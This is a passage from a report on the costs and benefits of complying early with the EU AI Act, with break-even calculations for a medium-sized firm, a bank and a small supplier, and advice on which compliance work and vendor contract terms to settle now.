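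Evidence from digital markets is discouraging. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. Even so, a lender should not budget for innovation offsets, and should treat any savings the compliance work reveals as a bonus.

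### A break-even calculation

Suppose a medium-sized firm can spend €200,000 on compliance now or in a year. At 8% interest, it would need to set aside about €185,200 today to have €200,000 in a year, so spending now costs it about €14,800. It also risks doing some of the work twice. If there is a 30% chance that later standards or amendments make 40% of the work useless, the expected waste is €24,000. The expected cost of starting early is therefore about €38,800.

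Early compliance work reduces the firm's chance of a serious failure during the year, such as a GDPR fine combined with a discrimination case. If the failure would cost €1.5 million and the work cuts its yearly probability from 5% to 3%, the expected saving is €30,000. That is €8,800 less than the work costs, so the firm needs other benefits, such as a new customer, to break even.

A small change in the assumptions reverses the result. The firm would gain €6,200 if early work cut the probability by three percentage points instead of two, but would lose €23,800 if it cut it by only one. The firm cannot learn the true figure from its own experience, because a failure that happens once every 20 or 30 years provides almost no data. An adviser who promises a precise return is therefore guessing how much early work reduces the probability.

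The inputs also differ by type of firm, and those below for the bank and the supplier are assumptions too. The bank borrows cheaply. It can also reuse more of its work under financial rules, so the table uses a 30% chance of losing 25% of the work for the bank and a 30% chance of losing 60% for the supplier.

| | Medium-sized firm | Large bank | Small supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | €200,000 | €1,000,000 | €60,000 |
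| Interest rate | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Cost of paying a year early | €14,800 | €47,600 | €7,800 |
| Expected waste | €24,000 | €75,000 | €10,800 |
| Cost of a serious failure | €1.5 million | €20 million | €300,000 |
| Reduction in yearly probability | 2 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| Expected loss avoided | €30,000 | €200,000 | €6,000 |
| Result | –€8,800 | +€77,400 | –€12,600 |

The bank gains from complying early because it has more to lose. The supplier would need a new contract to justify the spending. If a contract would bring €20,000 in profit, early compliance would have to raise the chance of winning it by 63 percentage points. That is plausible if one large customer insists on the documents, but not if the supplier only hopes they will impress a customer.

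An expected-value calculation understates the benefit of early compliance for a firm that a single loss could bankrupt. The supplier might sensibly pay more than €6,000 to avoid a 2% chance of bankruptcy, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants and borrowers, which the firm often does not have to pay for.

The calculation omits two other items that could matter more than the €8,800 shortfall. If the medium-sized firm has to hire someone to maintain its quality management system a year early, upkeep of €71,400 would increase its shortfall to €80,200. The calculation also omits the cost of missing the deadline, which an early start could make less likely. A lender that builds its own scoring system saves €72,000 a month with its lighter design, compared with having officers assess every application. If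 it were not ready in December 2027 and had to do without the system for two months, it would lose €144,000 in savings. An early start that made such a delay ten percentage points less likely would be worth €14,400, which is more than the original shortfall.

### Work worth doing now

The medium-sized firm can do only part of the work now. Suppose €120,000 of its budget pays for work that it would need under almost any rules, and €80,000 pays for paperwork tied to the current text. Doing only the first part now costs €8,900 in interest, with no expected waste. If that part achieves the full reduction in risk, the firm gains €21,100 instead of losing €8,800. If it achieves only half, the firm still gains €6,100.

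Early compliance looks much less worthwhile for the paperwork alone. Preparing it early costs €5,900 in interest and €24,000 in expected waste, and paperwork seldom prevents failures. It is worth doing early only if a customer asks for it or the firm would otherwise miss the deadline.

| Useful under almost any rules | Tied to the current text |
|---|---|
| A list of AI systems and the decisions they affect | The declaration of conformity and CE marking |
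| Tests for errors and for differences between groups | The entry in the EU database |
| Monitoring, and a way to stop the system and carry on without it | Technical documentation in the Act's prescribed format |
| Records of who decided what, and why | The questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Officers who can review a contested decision | A detailed match between controls and draft standards |

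Some compliance tasks can be started now and finished later. A provider can collect the facts for its technical documentation while engineers still remember why they made each choice, then put them in the required format later. Before the Commission finalizes the questionnaire, the lender can likewise work out how its scoring system might harm people.

Contract terms are also worth settling early, because they are easier to negotiate before a purchase than to change afterwards. The retail chain could ask its vendor for access to logs, help in explaining individual results, and advance notice of any change to the instructions that would require more recruiters. If it signs a three-year contract in early 2027 without these terms, it may spend two years under the high-risk duties with a tool it cannot properly monitor.
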